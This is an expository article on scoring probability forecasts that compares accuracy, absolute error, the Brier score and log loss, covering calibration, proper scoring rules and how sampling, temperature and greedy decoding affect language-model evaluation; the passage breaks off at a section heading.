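# Scoring probabilistic predictions: accuracy, absolute error and proper scoring rules

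## What does it mean to score a probability?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading predictions stated as probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the formula combines that probability with whether it rained to produce a single number. Scoring rules began in meteorology as a check on weather forecasts, and economists and psychologists adopted them to elicit people's beliefs. Machine-learning engineers now use them to evaluate and often train models. Several scoring rules are in common use, and they can rank the same two forecasters differently.

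A single probability is hard to grade because one outcome can prove it wrong only if it was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecaster had still given that outcome a 30% chance. The grader therefore scores many forecasts and averages the scores.

### Questions, forecasts and losses

The simplest case is a binary question, one with a yes-or-no answer: will it rain in Denver tomorrow, will this borrower default? Write $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ for yes and $y = 0$ for no. A forecast is a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 for yes. A loss, or score, is a number computed from $p$ and $y$, and here a lower number is better. Over $n$ questions the forecaster's result is the average loss,

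$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(p_i, y_i).$$

Because the outcome $y$ has only two values, any loss for a stated probability $p$ consists of two functions of $p$, one giving the loss when the event happens and the other giving the loss when it does not (Jolliffe and Stephenson, *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*).

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes such as "tumour" and "no tumour", is a forecaster in this sense whenever it outputs a probability. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, splits classification into two jobs: estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, and making a decision based on it, such as whether to take an umbrella. By default, scikit-learn's classifiers make the decision with a fixed threshold, answering yes when the probability is above 0.5. A small decision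 tree in the guide gives four cases probabilities of 0.06, 0.06, 0.96 and 0.96, so the answers are no, no, yes and yes. The guide describes 0.5 as a poor choice for most uses. A doctor looking for tumours would want to act at a much lower probability, because missing a cancer is far worse than doing an extra test.

### Four scores

The bluntest of the scores in common use is the 0-1 loss. It is 0 if the forecast lies on the same side of the threshold as the outcome and 1 if it does not:

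$$\ell_{0\text{-}1}(p,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p>\tfrac12 \text{ and } y=1,\ \text{or } p\le\tfrac12 \text{ and } y=0\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Accuracy is 1 minus the average 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a correct one. The forecast-verification pages of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, include an invented year of rain forecasts with 38 false alarms (rain was forecast but the day stayed dry) and 23 misses (a dry day was forecast but it rained). That makes 61 errors in 365 days, an average 0-1 loss of 0.167 and an accuracy of 83%.

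The other three scores use the probability itself:

$$\text{absolute error}=|y-p|$$

$$\text{Brier score}=(y-p)^2$$

$$\text{log loss}=-\big[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome, which is $1-p$ when the event happens and $p$ when it does not. The Brier score squares that distance. (Strictly, "mean absolute error" and "Brier score" refer to averages over many questions, but people also use "Brier score" for a single question.) Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, since the other term in its formula is always zero.

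Now suppose one forecaster says 0.55 and another says 0.95 to the same question.

| Outcome | Forecast | 0-1 loss | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.598 |
| Event happens | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
| Event does not happen | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.799 |
| Event does not happen | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 2.996 |

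Both forecasters have the same 0-1 loss whichever way the question turns out, but their other three scores differ. Moving from 0.55 to 0.95 lowers the absolute error by 0.40 if the event happens and raises it by 0.40 if it does not. The same move lowers the Brier score by 0.20 or raises it by 0.60, and lowers the log loss by about 0.55 or raises it by about 2.20. A forecast of 1 for something that does not happen has a 0-1 loss, absolute error and Brier score of 1, and an infinite log loss.

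An average over real-looking data brings out some further wrinkles. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works with 64 forecasts that take only five values:

| Stated probability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 8 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Events that happened | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Frequency | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The Brier score of this set is 0.199 and its mean absolute error is 0.359. Its log loss is infinite because the forecaster gave a probability of 0 to two events that happened and a probability of 1 to one that didn't. Its accuracy depends on how the twenty forecasts of exactly one half are counted. The scikit-learn rule counts them as no, which gives 18 errors and an accuracy of 72%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the rule used for language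 models, which counts them as yes. That gives 20 errors and an accuracy of 69%.

Sign conventions also vary between authors. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that some of the literature treats higher scores as better. The logarithmic score in Paleka and colleagues' list follows this convention. It has no minus sign, so it is always zero or negative, and the best forecaster has the highest score.

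Researchers commonly report several of these numbers together. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI systems that forecast future events, reports the Brier score and log loss alongside accuracy because accuracy "throws away the magnitude of a forecast".

### Calibration and resolution

Arguments about scores often involve two properties of a set of forecasts. The first is calibration, which meteorologists call reliability. Under the usual definition, given in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events they assign a probability of 30% happen in the long run, and likewise for every other probability. Kolassa's 64 forecasts are calibrated at 0.75, where 9 of 12 events happened, but badly calibrated at 0, where a quarter of the events happened. Dawid reports that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated.

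Part of the appeal of calibration is that it can be assessed without judging any single day's forecast. Dawid points out that nobody needs to settle what the "true" probability of rain was last Tuesday, or whether there was one. It is enough to take all the days with a 30% forecast and check whether it rained on about 30% of them.

The second property is resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate questions where yes is frequent from questions where it is rare. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it does rain on half of the 50% days. But only the first forecaster tells people which days will be rainy. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 0.25.

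Foster and Hart add a third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. These forecasts are not calibrated, because the 75% days are all wet and the 25% days are all dry. But their Brier score is 0.0625, far better than that of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. Anyone who kept a record could correct them by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Relabelling cannot help the forecaster who always says 50%, because every day has the same label. More generally, Zhu and Ebert write in a note on verifying weather forecasts that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot add resolution.

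The daily 50% is a special case of stating the base rate, the long-run frequency of yes among questions of a given kind. Meteorologists call it climatology. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning will be calibrated for as long as the climate holds. Bröcker (2018), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that this forecast is always reliable, but that most people would agree it is not very informative. It has no resolution, so it cannot help anyone choose between Tuesday and Wednesday for a picnic. DeGroot (1987) is harsher in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, which puts two experts at opposite ends of the class of well-calibrated ones. The perfect forecaster says only 0 or 1 and is always right, while the "useless forecaster" repeats the probability the listener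 already had.

Paleka and colleagues move the example to a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question per cardinal, on whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed one gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five questions in the 10% group comes out yes, so on paper the informed forecaster is worse calibrated. The example is a little unfair to calibration, because the frequency in a group of five questions can be 0% or 20% but never 10%. Still, it shows that calibration alone is a poor guide when there are few data. The informed forecaster's Brier score is slightly better, as it should be, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. Both forecasters have 99% accuracy, because neither gives any cardinal a probability above one half.

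The base rate is still a useful yardstick. If the base rate is $b$, a forecaster who always states it has an expected Brier score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A Brier score of 0.05 would be excellent on the first kind of question but slightly worse than always stating the base rate on the second. Weather researchers routinely adjust for this. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to $b(1-b)$. It is 0 for a forecaster who only matches the base rate (climatology) and 1 for a perfect forecaster.

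Averaging scores over both kinds of question can be misleading. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a test of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 rare-event questions at 5%. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better average, about 0.10. Which forecaster is more useful depends on what the forecasts are for. An earthquake insurer would presumably want the first.

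### The forecaster who plays the system

Work on scoring probabilities grew out of a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to check forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a recurring problem. Forecasters who know how they will be graded can do well by "hedging" or "playing the system". Working out which forecast will get the best mark is often easier than working out what the weather will do, so they end up forecasting something they do not expect. Brier thought it was hard, perhaps impossible, to design a check that never pushes forecasters in a bad direction. But he believed it could be done if they gave probabilities, and he proposed the squared-error score now named after him.

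Brier illustrated his score with actual forecasts for ten occasions, three of which had rain. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which doubles the figure, so on the modern scale the two scores are 0.095 and 0.21. He warned that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". When the Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts, some people objected to it. Brier attributed part of the objection to disillusionment, because the results had shown how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

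A score is proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability always makes their expected score worse. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state the general requirement clearly, in 1956. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, 0-1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, and absolute error is not proper.

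## Why does accuracy ignore confidence, and why does absolute error not?

Accuracy and absolute error both give a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. They differ for probabilities in between. To see how, suppose the event happens and consider each loss as the forecast $p$ rises from 0 to 1.

### The step and the line

The 0-1 loss is 1 when $p$ is below one half and 0 when it is above. Raising $p$ from 0.51 to 0.99 therefore leaves the loss unchanged, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 reduces the loss by 1, the largest possible reduction.

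Absolute error over the same range is $1-p$, a straight line that falls from 1 to 0. Moving the forecast one percentage point toward the outcome lowers the loss by 0.01, wherever the forecast started. If the event does not happen, the step goes up at one half and absolute error is $p$.

The next table shows how much each loss falls when a forecaster raises $p$ by 0.10 and the event happens.

| Move | 0-1 loss | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
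|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Suppose a forecaster moves the probability of a yes-or-no event a fixed amount toward the actual outcome. Absolute error falls by the same amount wherever the forecast started, while the 0-1 loss falls only if the move crosses 0.5. The Brier score and log loss fall most when the original forecast was far from the outcome.

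Take five questions and two models whose forecasts always fall on the same side of one half:

| Question | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | no | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | yes | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 4 | yes | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | no | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 80% |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Both models get question 4 wrong and the other four right, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Model B has the lower total absolute error. Its error on question 4 is larger than model A's, at 0.70 against 0.55, but its errors on the other four questions add up to only 0.45, against 1.55 for model A. If model A's forecast on question 4 rose from 0.45 to 0.55, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 100%, but its mean absolute error would fall only from 0.42 to 0.40.

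Because the line has the same slope everywhere, it doesn't matter which questions the probability goes to. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, write the mean absolute error in a form that makes this plain:

$$\text{MAE}=\pi_{\text{yes}}\,(1-\bar p_{\text{yes}})+\pi_{\text{no}}\,\bar p_{\text{no}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{yes}}$ and $\pi_{\text{no}}$ are the shares of questions that came out yes and no, and $\bar p_{\text{yes}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{no}}$ are the average forecasts on each kind. This notation is simpler than the original. Model A's average forecast was 0.533 on the three yes questions and 0.35 on the two no questions, which gives $0.6\times0.467+0.4\times0.35=0.42$. If model A had given 0.10 less to question 1 and 0.10 more to question 4, the total would still be 0.42.

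### Answering at random

Absolute error measures the distance between a forecast and the outcome, but for yes-or-no questions it is also the expected error rate of someone who answers at random, saying yes with the forecast probability.

Suppose a forecaster holds a probability $p$ and has to answer yes or no. The usual rule is to answer yes whenever $p$ is above one half. Another rule is to spin a wheel with a fraction $p$ of its rim marked "yes" and read off the answer. If the event happens, the answer is wrong when the wheel lands on "no", which has probability $1-p$. If the event does not happen, the answer is wrong when the wheel lands on "yes", which has probability $p$. In both cases

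$$P(\text{wrong answer})=|y-p|.$$

If a classifier draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, its expected accuracy is the average probability it gave to the true class, which equals 1 minus the mean absolute error. *Generalization and Robustness of Batched Weighted Average Algorithm* (2014) contains this result as a lemma about a classifier that answers 1 with the probability its model assigns to 1. İrsoy (2019) reaches the same result in *On Expected Accuracy*, using expected accuracy because ordinary accuracy is discontinuous at the decision boundary.

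In the five-question example, model A would get 58% of its answers right on average by spinning the wheel, and model B 77%. If they instead answer yes whenever the forecast is above one half, both get 80%. Absolute error responds to confidence because the wheel lands more often on the answer a model favors when its forecast is more confident.

Spinning a wheel to choose an answer is a poor way to make decisions. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who always answers yes is right 70% of the time, while one who spins a wheel that lands on yes 70% of the time is right with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$.

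### A threshold drawn at random

The second way to get the same number is to keep the forecast as it is and draw the threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, instead of fixing it at one half. The forecast counts as yes if $p>t$.

Say that $p=0.8$ and the event happens. The forecast counts as a yes, and so as correct, for every threshold below 0.8. It counts as an error for thresholds from 0.8 to 1, which make up a fifth of the range. In general, if the event happens, the thresholds that produce an error fill the interval from $p$ to 1, whose length is $1-p$. If it does not happen, they fill the interval from 0 to $p$. So

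$$\int_0^1 \ell_t(p,y)\,dt=|y-p|,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the 0-1 loss with the threshold at $t$.

Accuracy ignores confidence because it uses a single threshold. At a threshold of one half, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 are both above the line, so they get the same score. Absolute error is equivalent to averaging evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and raising a forecast from 0.51 to 0.99 crosses another 48% of them. The score at each threshold jumps when the forecast crosses it, and averaging all these steps gives a straight line, so absolute error changes steadily with confidence.

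Kolassa's 64 forecasts, with their five possible values, allow a check by hand. Every threshold between two neighbouring values produces the same answers, so there are just four cases to count:

| Threshold | Errors out of 64 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 0.25 | 30 | 46.9% |
| 0.25 up to 0.5 | 20 | 31.3% |
| 0.5 up to 0.75 | 18 | 28.1% |
| 0.75 up to 1 | 24 | 37.5% |
| **Average** | **23** | **35.9%** |

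The average error rate is 0.359, the same as the set's mean absolute error. An average can never be lower than all the numbers in it, so for any set of forecasts, at least one fixed threshold has an error rate no higher than the mean absolute error.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues generalize the result. They call a rule for setting the threshold a "threshold choice method", and different rules turn the same model into different classifiers. They also allow false alarms and misses to have different costs, and they average the loss over all ways of splitting the cost between the two, with every split equally likely.

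Their Theorem 2 covers a threshold that stays fixed whatever the costs. The average loss is then the error rate at that threshold. The proof takes a few lines: over all the splits, each kind of mistake has the same average cost, so every error ends up counting as one. Their Theorem 4 covers a threshold drawn uniformly at random from the probability scale, again without regard to the costs, and here the average loss is the mean absolute error. They regard a random threshold as a baseline for someone who knows nothing about the costs. (A threshold that follows the costs leads to the Brier score instead.)

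Learning theorists use a version of the random threshold, which *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) credits to a 2008 paper by Kalai and colleagues. If outcomes are coded as −1 and 1 and the threshold is drawn uniformly between them, a score $z$ gives the wrong answer with probability at most half the distance between $z$ and the outcome. The distance is halved because this scale is twice as long as the one from 0 to 1. The probability equals half the distance when $z$ is between −1 and 1, and is smaller when $z$ is outside that range. For example, a score of 1.6 for an outcome of 1 is never on the wrong side, but half its distance from the outcome is 0.3. A learning program can therefore fit its scores by keeping absolute error small, and the inequality limits how many yes-or-no mistakes to expect.

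### More than two answers

Many questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose there are $k$ of them and the forecaster gives each a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Code the outcome as a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. Write $u$ for the probability on the true class. The forecast falls short by $1-u$ on that class. The remaining probability, which is also $1-u$, sits on classes that should have had none. The summed absolute error is therefore

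$$(1-u)+(1-u)=2(1-u).$$

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, set this formula beside those for squared error and log loss. Absolute error and log loss depend only on $u$. Squared error also depends on how the forecaster spreads the rest of the probability. So does the 0-1 loss, which now compares the true class with its strongest rival. Two forecasts for a four-way question show the difference, with the true class listed first:

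| Forecast | Summed absolute error | Summed squared error | Log loss | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.92 | right |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | wrong |

With $k > 2$ classes, the step from wrong to right is not always at a probability of one half. The top answer is always right if the true class has probability above $1/2$ and wrong if it has probability below $1/k$. In between, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

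Because accuracy ignores confidence, it can suggest that a model prefers the truth when it doesn't. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares language models trained on text with random errors and models trained on text with coherent errors. At one model size, the first group solved 46.7% of the test problems and the second 31.7%, although a controlled comparison of likelihoods showed no preference for the truth. Random errors spread the probability of a wrong answer over many alternatives, so the right answer can become the most likely one without gaining any probability. The paper therefore treats the gap as a difference in behaviour and not as evidence of a preference.

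### Sampled answers and top answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator can have the model draw its answer at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable token (greedy decoding). Sampling is an everyday example of the wheel in the random-answer argument.

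Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers tests in which the model answers with a single token. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the expected score of a sampled answer is $u$, the model's probability for the correct token. A single sample is a noisy estimate of $u$ because it can only score 0 or 1. Miller therefore recommends using $u$ directly where possible, and otherwise averaging several samples per question. If the values of $u$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using them directly cuts the variance of the overall result by two thirds compared with one sample per question. Two samples per question cut it by a third, and four cut it by half.

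Some evaluators try to remove the noise by lowering the temperature $T$. Before the model samples, the computer raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so $T=1$ changes nothing. On a true/false question where the right answer has probability 0.6, the chance of sampling it becomes about 0.62 at $T=0.8$ and 0.69 at $T=0.5$, and it approaches 1 as $T$ approaches 0. Lowering the temperature therefore changes the graph of expected score against the original probability from a straight line toward a step at 0.5.

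Miller advises against using a low temperature unless it is itself the object of study. Suppose $u$ is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true/false questions. The average sampled score is 2/3. At temperature 0, the model gets every question with $u$ above one half right, which is three quarters of them, so the score rises to 3/4 although the underlying probabilities are the same. The true variance between questions also grows about fivefold, because the scores become zeros and ones instead of middling values, and more samples cannot reduce that variance.

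Repeated sampling leads back to the step if the evaluator lets the samples vote. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the standard result: a majority of $n$ independent samples, each right with probability $u>\tfrac12$, is right with probability at least $1-e^{-2n(u-1/2)^2}$. Below one half the majority tends toward being always wrong. On two-way questions the exact chances run as follows:

| Probability of the right answer | One sample | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Top answer |
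|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 75% | 98% | 100% |

"Accuracy" can refer to different functions of the same probability, so a careful report specifies which one it uses. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of what language models know, defines accuracy as the share of correct answers among eleven responses per question, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Ten responses are sampled at temperature 1 and one is the greedy answer, so expected accuracy is almost a straight-line function of the probability of a correct answer, with a small step where the greedy answer becomes correct.

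The choice of measure can change the size of a reported improvement. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems with a penalty for spreading its probability widely. Compared with ordinary training, the strongest penalty raised greedy accuracy from 49% to 58% and sampled accuracy from 38% to 57%. The best gains were 4.4 points greedy and 10.1 sampled on a programming test, and 5.2 greedy and 9.8 sampled on harder mathematics with a larger model.

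Dhanakshirur and colleagues set out to reduce the probability a model places on wrong answers. They argue that sampled accuracy is closer to this goal than greedy accuracy, which barely reflects that probability unless the top answer changes. They still put the greedy figures in the main paper. Their penalty sharpens the model's distribution, and sampling from a sharper distribution resembles sampling from the old one at a lower temperature, so some of the 19-point gain in sampled accuracy could come from sharpening alone. Lowering the temperature cannot produce the greedy gain, because it never changes which token is most probable.

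In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) describe a case where the gains seem to come mostly from sharpening. They followed a small language model through 13 stages of training that rewarded correct answers to arithmetic problems. Sampled first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts was already 94.5% at the start and ended at 96.9%. This second measure is also nearly a step function of the chance of success on each attempt, but the step is close to zero. A problem with a 1% chance per attempt is solved at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time.

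The most probable answer is harder to find when answers are long. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each point, which need not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, and starts with "B" 40% of the time and always ends the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces an answer of probability 0.3, while the answer that starts with "B" has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding can also make some models repeat themselves endlessly. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports that this put greedy and sampled accuracy 12 to 18 points apart for one family of mathematics models, while the two were within 1.7 points of each other for another family.

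The step also affects how progress looks over time. If a model's probability on the right answer climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 on a batch of similar true/false questions, greedy accuracy stays near zero and then jumps. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains many reports of "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. The survey accepts this explanation only in some cases, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures. In one test, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on multiple-choice exams with the probability of the correct choice, and the sudden improvement remained. So a jump in accuracy may come from the step or from the model, and we need the probabilities to tell which.

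### Confidence without grounds

Absolute error falls linearly as a forecast moves toward the outcome, whether or not the forecaster had reason to move it. Suppose seven out of ten similar events happen. A forecaster who gives each of them 0.7 is calibrated and has a mean absolute error of 0.42. A forecaster who gives each of them 0.9 is overconfident but has a mean absolute error of only 0.34. The extra confidence reduces the error by 0.2 on seven questions and increases it by 0.2 on the other three, so the mean falls. It would keep falling up to a forecast of 1, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives as the best report under absolute error for any event more likely than not.

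## Which scores reward an honest probability?

A forecaster who wants only a low mean absolute error should turn every 70% into 100%. To check whether another score has the same fault, we need to keep apart the probability a forecaster believes, $q$, and the probability the forecaster reports, $r$. The loss will be $\ell(r,1)$ if the event happens and $\ell(r,0)$ if it does not, so before the outcome is known the forecaster expects to lose

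$$L(r;q)=q\,\ell(r,1)+(1-q)\,\ell(r,0).$$

The forecaster can choose $r$ but not $q$. Reporting $r=q$ is always a best choice under a proper score and the only best choice under a strictly proper one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

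The same algebra applies to a forecaster who is sincerely mistaken, with $q$ as the real frequency of the event and $r$ as the probability the forecaster states. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* include an exercise in which Alice believes the true probability, Babur believes a different one, and students must explain why Alice scores better in the long run. Under absolute error she may not, as in the earlier example where forecasts of 0.9 beat calibrated forecasts of 0.7.

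Statisticians care about this second reading because they fit models by minimizing an average loss. With a strictly proper score, enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) define a proper score by this property, called Fisher consistency, in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*.

### Absolute error and the median

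Absolute error is $1-r$ if the event happens and $r$ if it does not, so the expected loss is

$$L(r;q)=q(1-r)+(1-q)r=q+r(1-2q).$$

The factor $1-2q$ does not contain $r$, so the expected loss is linear in the report $r$. If $q$ is above one half, the expected loss falls as $r$ increases, and the best report is 1. If $q$ is below one half, it rises as $r$ increases, and the best report is 0. If $q$ is exactly one half, every report has an expected loss of 0.5.

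If a forecaster believes an event has probability $q=0.7$ and reports $r$, the expected absolute error is $0.7-0.4r$. Reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. In general, the expected error is $2q(1-q)$ for an honest report and $\min(q,1-q)$ for a report of 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to $q$. The difference is largest at beliefs of 25% and 75%, where the honest report has an expected error of 0.375 and the extreme report 0.25. It is zero at beliefs of 0%, 50% and 100%.

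In general, the median minimizes the expected distance between a single-number forecast and the outcome. The median is the value that an uncertain quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If the forecast is below the median, the outcome is more likely to lie above the forecast than below it, so raising the forecast slightly shortens the distance more often than it lengthens it. For the same reason, lowering a forecast that is above the median reduces the expected distance. The mean minimizes the expected squared distance.

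A yes-or-no outcome that equals 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise has mean $q$. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so a forecaster scored by squared error does best to report $q$. Expected absolute error is minimized by the median, which is 1 when $q$ is above one half and 0 when it is below, so a forecaster scored that way does best to report the likelier outcome instead of its probability.

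Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how much this can mislead people who compare forecasters. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset's value and scored three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and predicted the true mean each day, the "optimist" always predicted 5, and the "pessimist" always predicted 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
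|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist knew nothing about the process, yet had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, who knew it completely. The statistician did worse because she reported means, and this asset's median was a little under half its mean. A fourth forecaster, who knew the process and reported medians, had an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance either how they will be scored or which feature of their beliefs to report, such as the mean or the median.

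When a question has more than two possible answers, absolute error can even reward complete certainty in an answer that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes that four answers have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The absolute error summed over the answers is $2(1-u)$, where $u$ is the probability reported for the correct answer. An honest report has an expected $u$ of $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$ and an expected loss of 1.4. Putting all the probability on the first answer raises the expected $u$ to 0.40 and lowers the expected loss to 1.2, the lowest that any report can achieve.

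An honest report would minimize the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, $|q-r|$, and Buja and colleagues accept this distance as a legitimate loss in Abraham Wald's older decision theory. But a grader cannot compute it, because the grader sees only whether the event happened.

Buja and colleagues also relate absolute error to hinge loss, which is used to train classifiers called support vector machines. They suggest that these machines may be the only case that truly bypasses estimating probabilities and predicts the yes-or-no answer directly. That is fine for someone who needs only the answer, but a problem for anyone who reads the output as a probability.

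### Squared error and log loss

The Brier score is $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it does not. Expanding the expected loss and then adding and subtracting $q^2$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}L(r;q)&=q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2\\&=r^2-2qr+q\\&=(r-q)^2+q(1-q).\end{aligned}$$

If an event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $r$, the expected Brier score is $(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero when $r=q$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) contains the same derivation for the event that a quantity stays below a given level.

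A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, so it remains even when the forecast is honest. Buja and colleagues warn that the expected squared error is not simply the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability.

For log loss the expected loss is $-q\ln r-(1-q)\ln(1-r)$. Its slope is zero where $q/r=(1-q)/(1-r)$, which holds only at $r=q$. It also splits into two parts:

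$$L(r;q)=\underbrace{-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{r}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The entropy is an honest forecaster's expected loss. The divergence, here the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra expected loss from misreporting, and it is zero only for an honest report. Waghmare and Ziegel define an entropy and a divergence this way for every score. For the Brier score, they are $q(1-q)$ and $(r-q)^2$.

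Here are the expected losses of a forecaster who believes 70%:

| Report | 0-1 loss | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.795 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
| **0.7 (honest)** | **0.30** | **0.42** | **0.21** | **0.611** |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

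The Brier score and log loss both have their lowest expected value at the honest report, but they penalize other reports differently. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 70% and says 90% adds 0.04 to their expected loss, and so does someone who believes 90% and says 70%. Under log loss, the first mistake adds 0.154 and the second adds 0.116, because overconfidence leaves very little probability for the less likely outcome. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by L. J. Savage that if the expected penalty for saying $r$ while believing $q$ always equals the penalty for saying $q$ while believing $r$, it must be proportional to $(q-r)^2$. So the Brier score is, up to scale, the only strictly proper score for yes-or-no questions with that symmetry.

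### Tangents to a curve

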